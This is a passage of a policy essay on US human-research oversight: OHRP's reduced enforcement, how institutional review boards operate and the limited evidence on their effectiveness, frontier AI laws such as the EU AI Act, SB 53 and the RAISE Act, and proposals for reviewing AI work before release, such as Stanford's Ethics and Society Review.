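Together, these two controls cover most academic medicine and most commercial drug development, but not research that is neither federally supported nor regulated by the FDA. In January 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between people online. The journal that published the results later acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. An AI company that experiments on how its chatbot affects users' moods would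 usually have no such obligation either.

For years OHRP had a partial remedy. American institutions could tick a box on the assurance form to apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. OHRP staff wrote in NCURA Magazine (2024) that ticking the box allowed the office to investigate studies that HHS had not funded. This extended federal oversight to privately funded work at universities, but not to a company like Facebook, because the arrangement was voluntary and covered only institutions that needed an assurance anyway.

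That option is almost certainly gone. In July 2025 OHRP announced plans to remove the box, as the government had said it would when it revised the Common Rule. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) gave notice of the new form, and HHS announced in April that the form was live. The April announcement did not mention the box, but OHRP's supporting statement for the form removes it and says that OHRP will no longer oversee research covered only by a voluntary commitment. Universities can still apply the Common Rule to all their research as internal policy. Some state protections may also change, because states such as Virginia had tied their own rules to the box, according to CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*.

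The new form also no longer requires institutions to name a statement of ethical principles to guide all their research on people, whatever its funding. The old form's terms suggested the Belmont Report as one option. OHRP said it removed the requirement because the revised Common Rule no longer includes it and because removing it reduces paperwork. Studies must still be reviewed. If research subjects turn out to be no worse off, that will be evidence that the rules and boards were protecting them without the formal commitment to principles. The evidence will be modest, because reviewers trained under the old arrangement are still there and the regulations already contain much of what the Belmont Report recommended.

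### The enforcer since 2025

The law behind the assurance has changed less than the office that enforces it. HHS terminated the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections on 31 March 2025 (OHRP, *SACHRP Committee*). The committee had advised on difficult questions since 2003, and its recent work included guidance on using AI in research on people. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) noted that its members were volunteers, so abolishing it would save very little money.

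OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job on 18 July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that NIH had agreed to pay for routine audits of the research it funds outside its own laboratories, but the plan stopped when the official who had promised the money retired. Klote also wanted to deregulate, and had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a post to test parts of the Common Rule by experiment. She complained that nobody had collected data on whether several of the 2018 changes to the rule worked. After her dismissal, she doubted that the remaining staff could take on anything new.

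Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, estimated that OHRP had about 10 staff left in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. A year later, 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26* (2026), from an advocacy group opposed to the cuts, counted 10 employees in an office designed for 42. It reported that the office had no division directors and about 13,000 institutions to oversee. An HHS spokeswoman told reporters that the office remained fully capable of doing its job.

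OHRP's own figures make that difficult to believe. From fiscal 2019 through the first quarter of fiscal 2025, it had between 10 and 17 active cases in every quarter. The number then fell to five, and to two in each of the last two quarters of fiscal 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 it was three, none of them routine evaluations. Meanwhile, complaints about research on people rose from 25 in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to 47 a year later. OHRP can handle some allegations informally, without telling the public, so the number of cases understates its activity. Still, the fall coincides closely with the loss of staff.

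One investigation illustrates how much work is involved. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, OHRP then found problems throughout the institute, including in how its ethics board reviewed research. An unsigned Puresource News summary reports that OHRP stopped all HHS-funded clinical research there and lifted the ban in October 2024. The institute then agreed to monthly progress reports and at least one inspection within a year, but the inspection had not taken place. The 27 UNIHTED newsletter also mentions delayed oversight of an institution where a participant had died.

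The rules themselves may also change. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* proposes to simplify the Common Rule, exempt more low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists a proposed rule on exemptions and review boards. Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the plans also included a new definition of undue influence on vulnerable subjects, though the rule had not yet appeared. Gill strongly opposes the changes, whereas researchers have long complained that the existing rules waste time on harmless studies. Whether or not the rules change, very few people are now left to enforce the duty that remains in force.

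### The laws that bind frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on frontier developers. Whether a developer is covered depends partly on how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model, a rough measure of the model's capability.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
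| Who is covered | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | Prepare technical documents; for the largest models, also test them and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
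| Who inspects | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | No routine inspector; the state emergency office receives reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator receives reports |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The company decides for itself whether the model is ready, and the authorities can respond afterwards.

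The AI Act gives its enforcer the most power. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that refuse to sign it must still obey the Act.

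The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The office can ask for documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model's source code. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. This power is the nearest thing in AI law to suspending an assurance. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how readily it will use them.

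The AI Act applies at a later stage than the Common Rule. A medical researcher needs approval before enrolling the first subject, but the Act largely exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market. This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from customers using the model, but less sense if a model could cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

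SB 53 works more like an assurance. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about the risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

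An assurance, however, commits a university to rules the government wrote, while SB 53 mostly commits a developer to rules it wrote itself. A company can therefore satisfy the law by setting a low standard and meeting it. Publication offers some protection because critics can compare companies' frameworks, but no state official has to agree that a framework is adequate.

The penalty is also small. The main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, although a company could be fined for several violations. At the same revenue, the AI Act's maximum would be at least $15 million. Johns Hopkins stood to lose access to $277 million a year in research money.

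New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. The final act still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office dedicated to overseeing them. With a permanent staff, that office might learn enough to notice when a company's report is misleading.

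There appears to be no comparable federal statute as of December 2026. Federal politicians have spent more effort trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general law pre-empting state AI laws since then. Like the assurance, the order attaches a condition to federal money, but it does so to discourage regulation of developers.

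### What could replace the grant

The assurance works because a university would struggle to replace the federal government as a source of research money. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors, customers and larger technology companies, so they could decline a federal AI research grant if they disliked its safety conditions. Such conditions would still bind university laboratories that accepted the grants, but most of those laboratories cannot afford to train a frontier model.

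Governments could also use their contracts to buy AI to require that developers have their models independently tested. A contract could even apply that requirement to everything the company releases, much as universities once extended the Common Rule to their privately funded research by ticking a box. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Procurement conditions are therefore feasible, but their content depends on the current administration's priorities.

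The more a company values a government contract, the more the contract's conditions can influence it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Losing these deals would have meant little immediate loss of income, but the companies evidently wanted federal customers, perhaps for prestige or to win larger contracts later. Procurement could therefore influence developers that want government business, but it is unlikely to restrain one that has plenty of private customers and finds the conditions expensive.

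Access to the market is a better substitute, because privately financed companies need customers. The FDA's power over drug companies rests on control of market access, and the AI Act applies the same idea to any developer that wants to sell in Europe. A company can stay away, at least for a while. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about the rules. But giving up the whole European market would cost a large developer far more than losing a research grant.

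A drug company must show the FDA that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so delay hurts the company and the agency can wait for better evidence. The AI Office usually has to build its case after a model's release, when businesses may already depend on the model and will object to losing it. A legislature could give the AI Office the FDA's advantage by requiring approval before release, but this would slow down useful products as well as dangerous ones.

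Even then, control over sales would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. A company might use its most capable system to write software or conduct research for months before offering it to anyone, or might never offer it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives the office no power to inspect a model or make a company stop using it.

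## How institutional review boards work and what is known of their effects

The federal rules leave most of the judgement about which experiments are acceptable to institutional review boards (IRBs), which examine studies one at a time. The United States had 2,303 active boards in April 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Universities ran 56% of them. The rest belonged to hospitals, government bodies, private organisations and independent firms that review other people's research for a fee.

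### From protocol to decision

How closely a board looks at a study depends mainly on the risk. A sleep researcher's anonymous questionnaire about bedtimes, for example, is exempt from review. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the text of the regulation, also exempts most research on ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food and, under certain conditions, brief, harmless experiments in which adults agree to play an online game or solve puzzles. OHRP advises institutions not to let researchers decide for themselves that their work is exempt.

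For the second project, the researcher wants to take small blood samples from healthy adults. The risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than people encounter in daily life or in a routine medical examination, so the study can have an expedited review. The board's chair or another experienced member reads the protocol (the written plan of the study) and can approve it alone, but only the full board can reject it.

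The board must review the third project, a trial of a new sleeping drug, at a meeting. More than half of its members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are outside science, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no connection to the institution, personally or through close family. One person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so a board of five may legally contain four of the institution's own scientists. An outside member does not have to be present for a vote.

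Members with a conflicting interest in a project must stay out of its review, except to answer the board's questions. But GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, by Eric Campbell and colleagues, in which a quarter of those who reported conflicts had voted on a protocol despite having a conflict.

The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. A study that needed review by the full board normally comes back for continuing review at least once a year, until the researchers are only analysing data or following patients through their ordinary care. Since 2019 most low-risk studies under the Common Rule have not needed this yearly review, though the FDA still requires it for the trials it regulates. The board can also send someone to watch researchers obtain consent,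 and it can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

An institution cannot authorise a study that its review board has not approved, though it may block one that the board has approved. This power to refuse is probably the board's most important, because the institution often stands to gain money or prestige from the research. However, the rule does not stop an institution from appointing members who seldom refuse.

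### What the board has to find

Before approving a study, the board must be satisfied on each of the points below, which come from section 46.111 of the regulation.

| What the board must find | Closest Belmont principle |
|---|---|
| The study exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk | Beneficence |
| The remaining risks are reasonable, given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge | Beneficence |
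| The selection of subjects is equitable | Justice |
| Researchers will seek informed consent | Respect for persons |
| Researchers will document consent, unless the board waives this | Respect for persons |
| Where appropriate, the plan includes monitoring of the data to keep subjects safe | Beneficence |
| Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and confidentiality | Respect for persons |
| Subjects who are vulnerable to pressure have additional safeguards | Respect for persons, justice |

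SACHRP (2023), the committee that advised HHS on research ethics until 2025, linked consent, the weighing of risks and benefits, and fair selection to the three principles in this way. The other pairings are looser. For example, privacy could just as well come under beneficence, because it also protects people from harm.

The regulation cites the Belmont Report by name in its instructions to the heads of government agencies, who must follow the report's principles when they judge whether an activity is covered or waive parts of the regulation. Board members, by contrast, can do their whole job from the list of criteria without opening the report. This fits Mittelstadt's observation that doctors mostly follow policies that already incorporate the principles.

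The list also has a gap carried over from the principles. A board must find the risks "reasonable", but the regulation does not specify how much risk is reasonable for a given amount of knowledge. Two competent boards can therefore apply the same criterion to the same protocol and disagree.

### The effects a board should ignore

Under the regulation, boards should not treat the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within their responsibility. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

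If a study takes blood from volunteers to learn how a virus evades the immune system, the board should consider the risks of drawing blood, the confidentiality of the samples and the consent form. The possibility that somebody might later use the results to make the virus more dangerous is outside the board's responsibility, though another committee may have to consider it.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. Members of a university committee have no special ability to predict how society will use a discovery, and they could easily use such predictions to block work whose conclusions they dislike. A study of a welfare programme might persuade Congress to abolish the programme, but that would be a poor reason to forbid the study.

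Still, the limit is lopsided, because a board counts the importance of the expected knowledge as a reason to accept risk but is not allowed to count what people could do with that knowledge as a reason to refuse. Critics such as Stevens and Evans complained that the vocabulary of principles made it hard to ask whether a line of research should go ahead at all. The regulation largely keeps review boards from considering that question. The limit would matter even more in AI development, where many of the feared harms would fall on people who never took part in a study.

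### Who checks the boards

The FDA and OHRP both inspect boards. GAO found that the FDA completed 1,599 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, an average of 133 a year, which covered roughly 13% of the relevant organisations annually. OHRP has a small staff that also handles complaints, and it aims for three or four routine inspections a year, about 0.2% of the 1,641 organisations it oversees. Over the same 12 years, it completed 29 routine inspections and 59 in response to allegations.

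The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine ones. The two figures measure different things, since the FDA puts lesser violations in a separate category, but OHRP's inspections are also more thorough, which probably explains some of the difference. The FDA samples up to three protocols per inspection, whereas OHRP sends eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two meetings.

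Many of the violations concern paperwork. The most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP's findings included more serious faults, such as boards approving research without enough information about the risks.

One of OHRP's cases shows how difficult the substantive questions can be. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 hospitals gave premature babies either a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within the accepted range, to see which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. Babies on the lower level had less eye disease but died significantly more often. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent form approved by the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, had failed to describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. It then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance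 on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. The guidance was still unfinished in January 2023, so boards could hardly be sure what the standard required.

### Boards for hire

Independent boards made up only 2% of review boards in 2021, but they reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs, up from 25% in 2012, and overtook the universities that year. The pandemic may have exaggerated the end of that rise, because it interrupted research at universities and hospitals. Investors have also bought and merged many independent boards. In 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the FDA's data.

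A firm paid to review studies may want to please the companies that send them. Most of the experts GAO interviewed were concerned that the pursuit of profit or speed could distract boards owned by private equity from possible harm to subjects. University boards also have a conflict, since their employers depend on research grants. Independent boards often have better-trained staff than university boards and meet more frequently. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample did not let people from the business side serve as members.

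Seven percent of the FDA's inspections of independent boards led to official action, compared with 4% of its inspections of all boards. The difference is small, and it reflects compliance with procedure more than the safety of subjects.

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested independent boards by inventing a medical device, writing a protocol for testing it on people and sending the protocol to three boards. One approved it. That board agreed to stop reviewing new studies regulated by the FDA, and later closed. The investigators also registered a fictitious review board with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Department officials replied that they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. OHRP later added a notice to its website warning that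 registration is not evidence of a board's competence.

Three boards are too few to show how often such a trick would work, and investigators who set out to deceive may be harder to catch than careless researchers. Even so, this was a rare test of whether a board notices a bad study, which is what matters. It also showed that if an honest board rejected a company's study, the company might have been able to invent a board to approve it.

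### Four recommendations

In 2023 GAO concluded that neither agency had assessed whether boards protect research subjects. Government inspectors had been urging officials since 1998 to develop ways of measuring this. GAO made four recommendations, and in mid-2026 it still listed three as open, based on information through December 2025.

GAO recommended that OHRP correct its data on how much research each board reviews, which both agencies use in choosing where to inspect. In one organisation with eight boards, staff had reported the total for all eight as each board's own figure. OHRP has drafted new forms and instructions. GAO also recommended that OHRP assess each year whether it inspects enough boards. According to GAO, OHRP has begun work on a new way of selecting boards to inspect, but HHS expects staff cuts to slow its progress.

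The FDA has moved further on the equivalent recommendation. It calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times its current number. It also found that independent boards, which reviewed about half of the research it regulates, made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect the busy independent boards at least once every five years, and GAO expects to close the recommendation after it sees the revised procedures.

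GAO has closed the fourth recommendation, on measuring effectiveness, as "implemented". HHS did what GAO asked by consulting SACHRP, holding public meetings and hearing experts discuss four possible methods, but it did not adopt any of them. SACHRP, the committee that was working on the question, no longer exists, and the government still has no answer.

### What boards talk about

Academic researchers have studied how boards behave. *How Closely Do Institutional Review Boards Follow the Common Rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) compared board discussions of 104 protocols with the criteria in the regulation, using recordings of 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009.

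Boards paid more attention to consent than to other criteria. Lidz and colleagues found that members discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and asked questions about it or requested changes in 92. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critique of the review system, points out that in 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, nobody addressed ways of reducing the risk. In at least half of the reviews, nobody compared risks with benefits. When a protocol excluded a group without explaining why, boards did not discuss the exclusion 60% of the time.

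The National Commission added fair selection of subjects to the older requirements. Judging by the last figure, boards seem to have taken up this requirement less reliably than consent. However, the figure covers only unexplained exclusions, and a board might react more strongly to a researcher who recruited only poor or captive subjects.

Board members who don't raise an issue in a meeting may still have considered it, since they may have found a satisfactory answer in the application. Lidz, quoted in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, called the discussions thoughtful and serious and said that they "just sometimes don't cover everything". He suggested that staff could check privacy arrangements against a list, leaving members more time for safety. However, these boards were at leading institutions and their members knew that researchers were recording them, so typical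 boards may well do worse when no one is recording.

Boards are better at sorting studies into the right kind of review. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, compared 313 approved protocols with OHRP's decision charts. Among the 140 that had gone to a full board, the type of review matched the charts 97.8% of the time. This suggests that boards apply the rules competently, but a board can choose the right kind of review for a dangerous study and still approve it.

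No systematic review of the American research on boards had been published when Abbott and Grady began *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011). GAO later consulted their review and three others that examined published studies or tools for assessing quality. Based on these reviews and its own interviews, GAO concluded that no validated measure existed of how well boards protect people. Researchers can count days, votes and requested changes, but they have no accepted way to count the injuries that boards prevent.

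Boards appear to have become more active since the 1960s. In 1969 Bernard Barber and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 300 institutions with biomedical boards, and 34% of the boards had never modified or rejected a project, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Four decades later, the boards that Lidz and colleagues recorded raised something about consent in 88% of reviews. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but the contrast is large. Its cause is harder to identify, because regulations, principles, training and fear of penalties all arrived in between.

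### Delay, inconsistency and paperwork

Researchers complain that boards are slow and care too much about documents. *From anonymity to “open doors”*, a study of how boards respond to such complaints, reports that some critics think boards practise an "ethics of documentation". Critics also object that boards reviewing the same protocol demand different changes, which delays studies and makes results from several hospitals hard to compare.

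Review delays research, but the length of the delay varies widely. A RAND study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, cited by GAO, found that a full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two independent boards reported about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions reported about 18 weeks. Part of the difference arises because some reviewers are volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also try to improve a study's design, which takes time but could make the research more useful.

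A delay is a needless burden only if the review that causes it adds no protection, which is difficult to show. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) examined the evidence that review burdens research. It singled out research at several centres, where review by many local boards was likely to be burdensome, and noted that nobody gathered systematic national evidence on the effects of review. Since 2020 the US government has required most federally supported studies that involve more than one American institution to use a single board. This removes contradictory demands from different boards, but it also means that a hospital must often rely on a distant board whose quality it cannot judge.

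Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, makes the more radical complaint that delays in ethics review kill patients. A board sees the volunteer who is harmed by an experimental treatment, but not the patient who dies before the treatment arrives. Pearce adds that board members decide how much risk is acceptable for people with fatal diseases that the members do not have. Pearce would let terminally ill patients decide for themselves and have the board make sure that they are well informed.

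Much of Pearce's evidence concerns the FDA rather than review boards. The economic studies Pearce cites mostly measure the effects of requiring proof that a drug works. Producing that proof takes years, whereas an ethics review usually takes weeks or months. The appeal to autonomy is stronger, because it uses the Belmont Report's first principle to argue against the boards. But dying patients are also unusually easy to exploit, and informed consent is of little use if the experiment is too badly designed for anyone to learn from it.

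### The Michigan checklist

Critics of review boards most often cite a case that began with a plan to prevent infections. Doctors in intensive care run tubes called central lines into large veins, and bacteria that enter along the tube can kill the patient. Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care specialist at Johns Hopkins, worked with Michigan hospitals to promote five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and wearing full sterile dress, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines that were no longer needed. A checklist helped staff follow these precautions, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one.

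In 2006 Pronovost and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the median infection rate across 103 intensive-care units had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, but the precautions were already standard advice.

The Johns Hopkins board had treated the project as exempt. After a complaint, OHRP decided in 2007 that this was wrong. The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and OHRP concluded that the project qualified because the team had introduced a programme, collected data on infections and published the findings. It held that the project needed a proper review and that the researchers should have addressed consent. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, protested in the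 *New York Times* that December that the office had shut down a programme that was saving lives. He reported that Johns Hopkins had also halted plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island.

In February 2008 OHRP announced that Michigan's hospitals could continue using the checklist because it was now only for patient care. It added that the earlier research would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

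OHRP's reading of the definition was defensible, but it led to a result that was hard to justify. Doctors could tell colleagues to wash their hands without ethical approval, but needed it to study systematically whether the instruction worked. Stopping the programme posed a considerable risk to patients, far greater than the tiny risk of having their infections counted.

The case is an awkward argument against review boards, though, because the board had let the project through and the federal office caused the trouble. People at Johns Hopkins already knew from the 2001 suspension that federal action was a serious threat. The more lasting damage may have been to other boards, which learned that leniency could bring an investigation. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* (2008), about research on improving health care for veterans, describes the likely result.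 Boards that lack clear guidelines and worry about liability are at risk of imposing unnecessary standards on research meant to get proven treatments to patients.

### Harm that leaves no trace

Defenders of the boards reply that their main benefits leave almost no record. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the protocol may drop a risky procedure, add a safety test or rewrite the consent form before submitting it, or may abandon a bad idea altogether. If the board then receives an acceptable study, it approves it, and nothing in its files shows that it prevented anything. On this view, the boards of 1969 that had never changed a project might have been diligent but received proposals that researchers had already prepared carefully.

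Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania point out that the burdens of review are well studied and the benefits are not, partly because it is easier to document a harm that occurred than one that a board prevented. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding from the published research that the burdens outweigh the benefits.

But few refusals are not enough to show that boards work by deterrence, because useless boards would also refuse few proposals. The files also don't record Pearce's patients who die waiting for a treatment, so neither side's count of lives saved or lost can be checked against them.

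Some of the proposed measurements would not show whether boards protect participants either. During the revision of the Common Rule, officials considered a national database of research injuries and other adverse events. Critics doubted that it would support general conclusions, because the reports would come from very different settings. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, however careful it is. A board is also only one of several protections, so a low injury rate might be due to a cautious sponsor or a skilled nurse.

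SACHRP accepted that inspections, accreditation and staff training are only proxies for effectiveness. It borrowed a definition of a good board as one whose well-trained, well-supported members deliberate carefully and promote protection without imposing excessive burdens. That definition mostly describes how a board should work, and training and careful deliberation do not establish that a board is effective.

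Mock protocols are more promising. Officials could send the same deliberately flawed study to a few hundred boards and count how many found the flaws. GAO, which includes mock protocols among the methods it suggests, ran a crude version with three boards in its undercover test. This would measure how well boards catch flaws, but not whether the prospect of review deters scientists from proposing harmful studies. To study deterrence, researchers could compare what scientists propose before and after a rule change, such as the wider exemptions that took effect in 2019. If newly exempt studies became riskier or their consent forms worse, that would suggest that the prospect of review had been doing some good.

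The best evidence that boards protect people is the kind of study they would now stop. In 1963 no outside committee had to review the plan for the undisclosed cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn. If a researcher openly proposed such a study today, a board would reject it for lacking informed consent, and the institution could not overrule that decision. So boards almost certainly make some flagrant abuses harder to carry out in the open. They are less dependable when members have to discover the danger themselves, as with the hexamethonium that killed Ellen Roche, or when a researcher conceals what is happening.

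Review boards clearly change consent forms, and they have the legal power to stop a study. Beyond that, the claim that they work rests mostly on its plausibility. After some sixty years of compulsory review in the United States, nobody has measured how many injuries boards prevent, or how many patients suffer because a useful study started late. Boards intervene far more often now than they did in 1969, but the record since 1979 does not show how much the Belmont principles improved the committees that already existed.

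## Review before release in AI development

A psychologist at an American university wants to know whether a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend, makes lonely teenagers feel better or worse. She plans to give it to 100 fifteen-year-olds for two months and compare their moods with those of 100 others. An institutional review board will have to approve the study, because of either federal funding or university policy. The exemption for brief, harmless experiments won't apply, because it covers only adults. The board will normally require the parents' permission and the teenagers' agreement, and will probably ask what happens if a participant tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

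The company that makes the chatbot can usually release it to millions of teenagers without asking any such board. It can also run a split test, giving half its users a warmer, more talkative version and keeping whichever version people use longer. The company is outside the Common Rule, as Facebook was in 2012, and the FDA has no authority over the chatbot unless the company sells it as a treatment. The company's lawyers may worry about lawsuits, but nobody outside the company has to review the plan first. As with the Michigan checklist, the rules are stricter for studying a practice than for adopting it.

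### Why so much AI research needs no approval

The Common Rule protects "human subjects", which it defines narrowly. *Institutional Review Board Approval* (Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady) summarises the definition as a living, identifiable person who receives the intervention under study or whose identified data or specimens the researchers use. A team that trains a model on medical records without names, or on public web pages, will often have no human subjects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Stanford, adds that boards at universities like Stanford treat a study of an algorithm as research about the algorithm rather than about human subjects. If a project does reach a board, the rule against considering long-range effects still keeps it from considering most of the harm that a finished system might do to society.

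Some researchers want to apply the Belmont Report's principles anyway. In 2024, NIST, the US government's standards agency, described a proposal by several of its staff to do so. They pointed out that people whose words or photographs end up in training data may never have consented, which conflicts with respect for persons. On justice, the Belmont Report was concerned mainly with researchers who used vulnerable groups too readily, but the NIST staff also emphasized exclusion, since a face recognition system may fail people whom its developers left out of the data. The staff were not asking for regulation, and one of them, Kristen Greene, said that ethical review is a choice for private companies.

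The Common Rule would need two changes to protect people who are harmed by a company's AI system but never took part in a study. It would have to apply to companies it doesn't cover now, and its definition of a human subject would have to include those people. Each existing form of AI review deals with part of this problem.

### Review as a condition of funding

Scholars at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI agreed not to release a grant until the applicants had completed the review.

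Applicants write a statement describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must then propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applies them. This is close to what Beauchamp and Childress call specification. The organisers added the second step because researchers had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

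HAI first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two academics read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, and its chairs can then ask the researchers for changes. If the chairs and researchers can't agree, the panel may recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

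One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. Another team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. The team promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers, and the panel accepted that. The commitment about teachers affects the system's design, but an explanation in a research paper is unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

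In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and it eventually supported every project. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because only researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects replied, and the panel had recommended funding all of those projects. Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review.

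By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These numbers reflect what reviewers and researchers worry about, but don't measure whether the finished systems did less harm.

One case from the later years shows a benefit of review that usually leaves no record, and defenders of medical review boards can rarely point to a similar example. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They consulted federal officials and industry leaders, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help.

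Larger funders could copy the idea. The US National Science Foundation already asks applicants about their project's "broader impacts". However, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders tend to word such questions in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Frontier developers don't depend on these grants, but their managers also allocate resources. Bernstein and colleagues suggest making new staff positions conditional on review. Making computing time conditional on review would probably give reviewers more influence at a frontier developer, because no team can train a large model without it.

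### The Zurich experiment

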